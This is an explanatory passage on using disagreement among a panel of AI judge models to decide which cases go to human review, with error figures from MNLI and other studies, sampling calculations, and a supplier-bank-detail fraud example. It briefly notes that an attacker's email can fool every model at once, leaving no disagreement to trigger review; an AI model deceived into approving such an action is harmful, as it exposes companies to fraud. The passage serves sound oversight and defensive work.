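Checking every case takes too much work, so designers often send a case to a person only when the models disagree. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with eleven models, measures disagreement after the vote to help decide what needs human review. Disagreement is a useful trigger for review. On MNLI, Kohli's judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and those items contained about 251 of the majority's 280 errors. A perfect reviewer who read every disputed item would therefore remove about 90% of the errors, but would have to read 68% of the items.

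The other 29 errors were unanimous, so this reviewer would never see them. They made up 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts. He and colleagues report worse figures. Their three agents agreed on 1,068 questions. Their count assumes that one side was right in every split, and on that assumption about 26% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The majority was wrong equally often when the agents disagreed.

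If an attacker's email fools every model, there is no disagreement to warn that something is wrong. Agreement among the models is therefore no reason to skip a check on an action that is costly or hard to reverse, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

A company can have people check a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, checking 32 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If people check 300 and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

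Finding rare errors requires a more targeted sample. Suppose the panel unanimously approves 10,000 emails and 10 of them are fraudulent. A random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of the ten. But if all ten are among 500 emails that ask for a change of payment details, checking 300 of those would find about six. The company should still check some of the other emails, since the next fraud may take a different form. To estimate the overall error rate, the company has to weight each checked email by the number of emails it represents.

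The reviewers shouldn't see the panel's verdict before they reach their own, because they may defer to it. They also need a source other than the email, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file. Otherwise a convincing forgery may fool them too, and they will record the shared error as a correct decision.

The company can also use the marked cases to work out the accuracies that weighted votes need, to give CARE examples for identifying quality, and to select the panel's members. It can't replace most of this human marking with another model of similar ability. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for the judge's bias can more than halve the number of marked answers needed.
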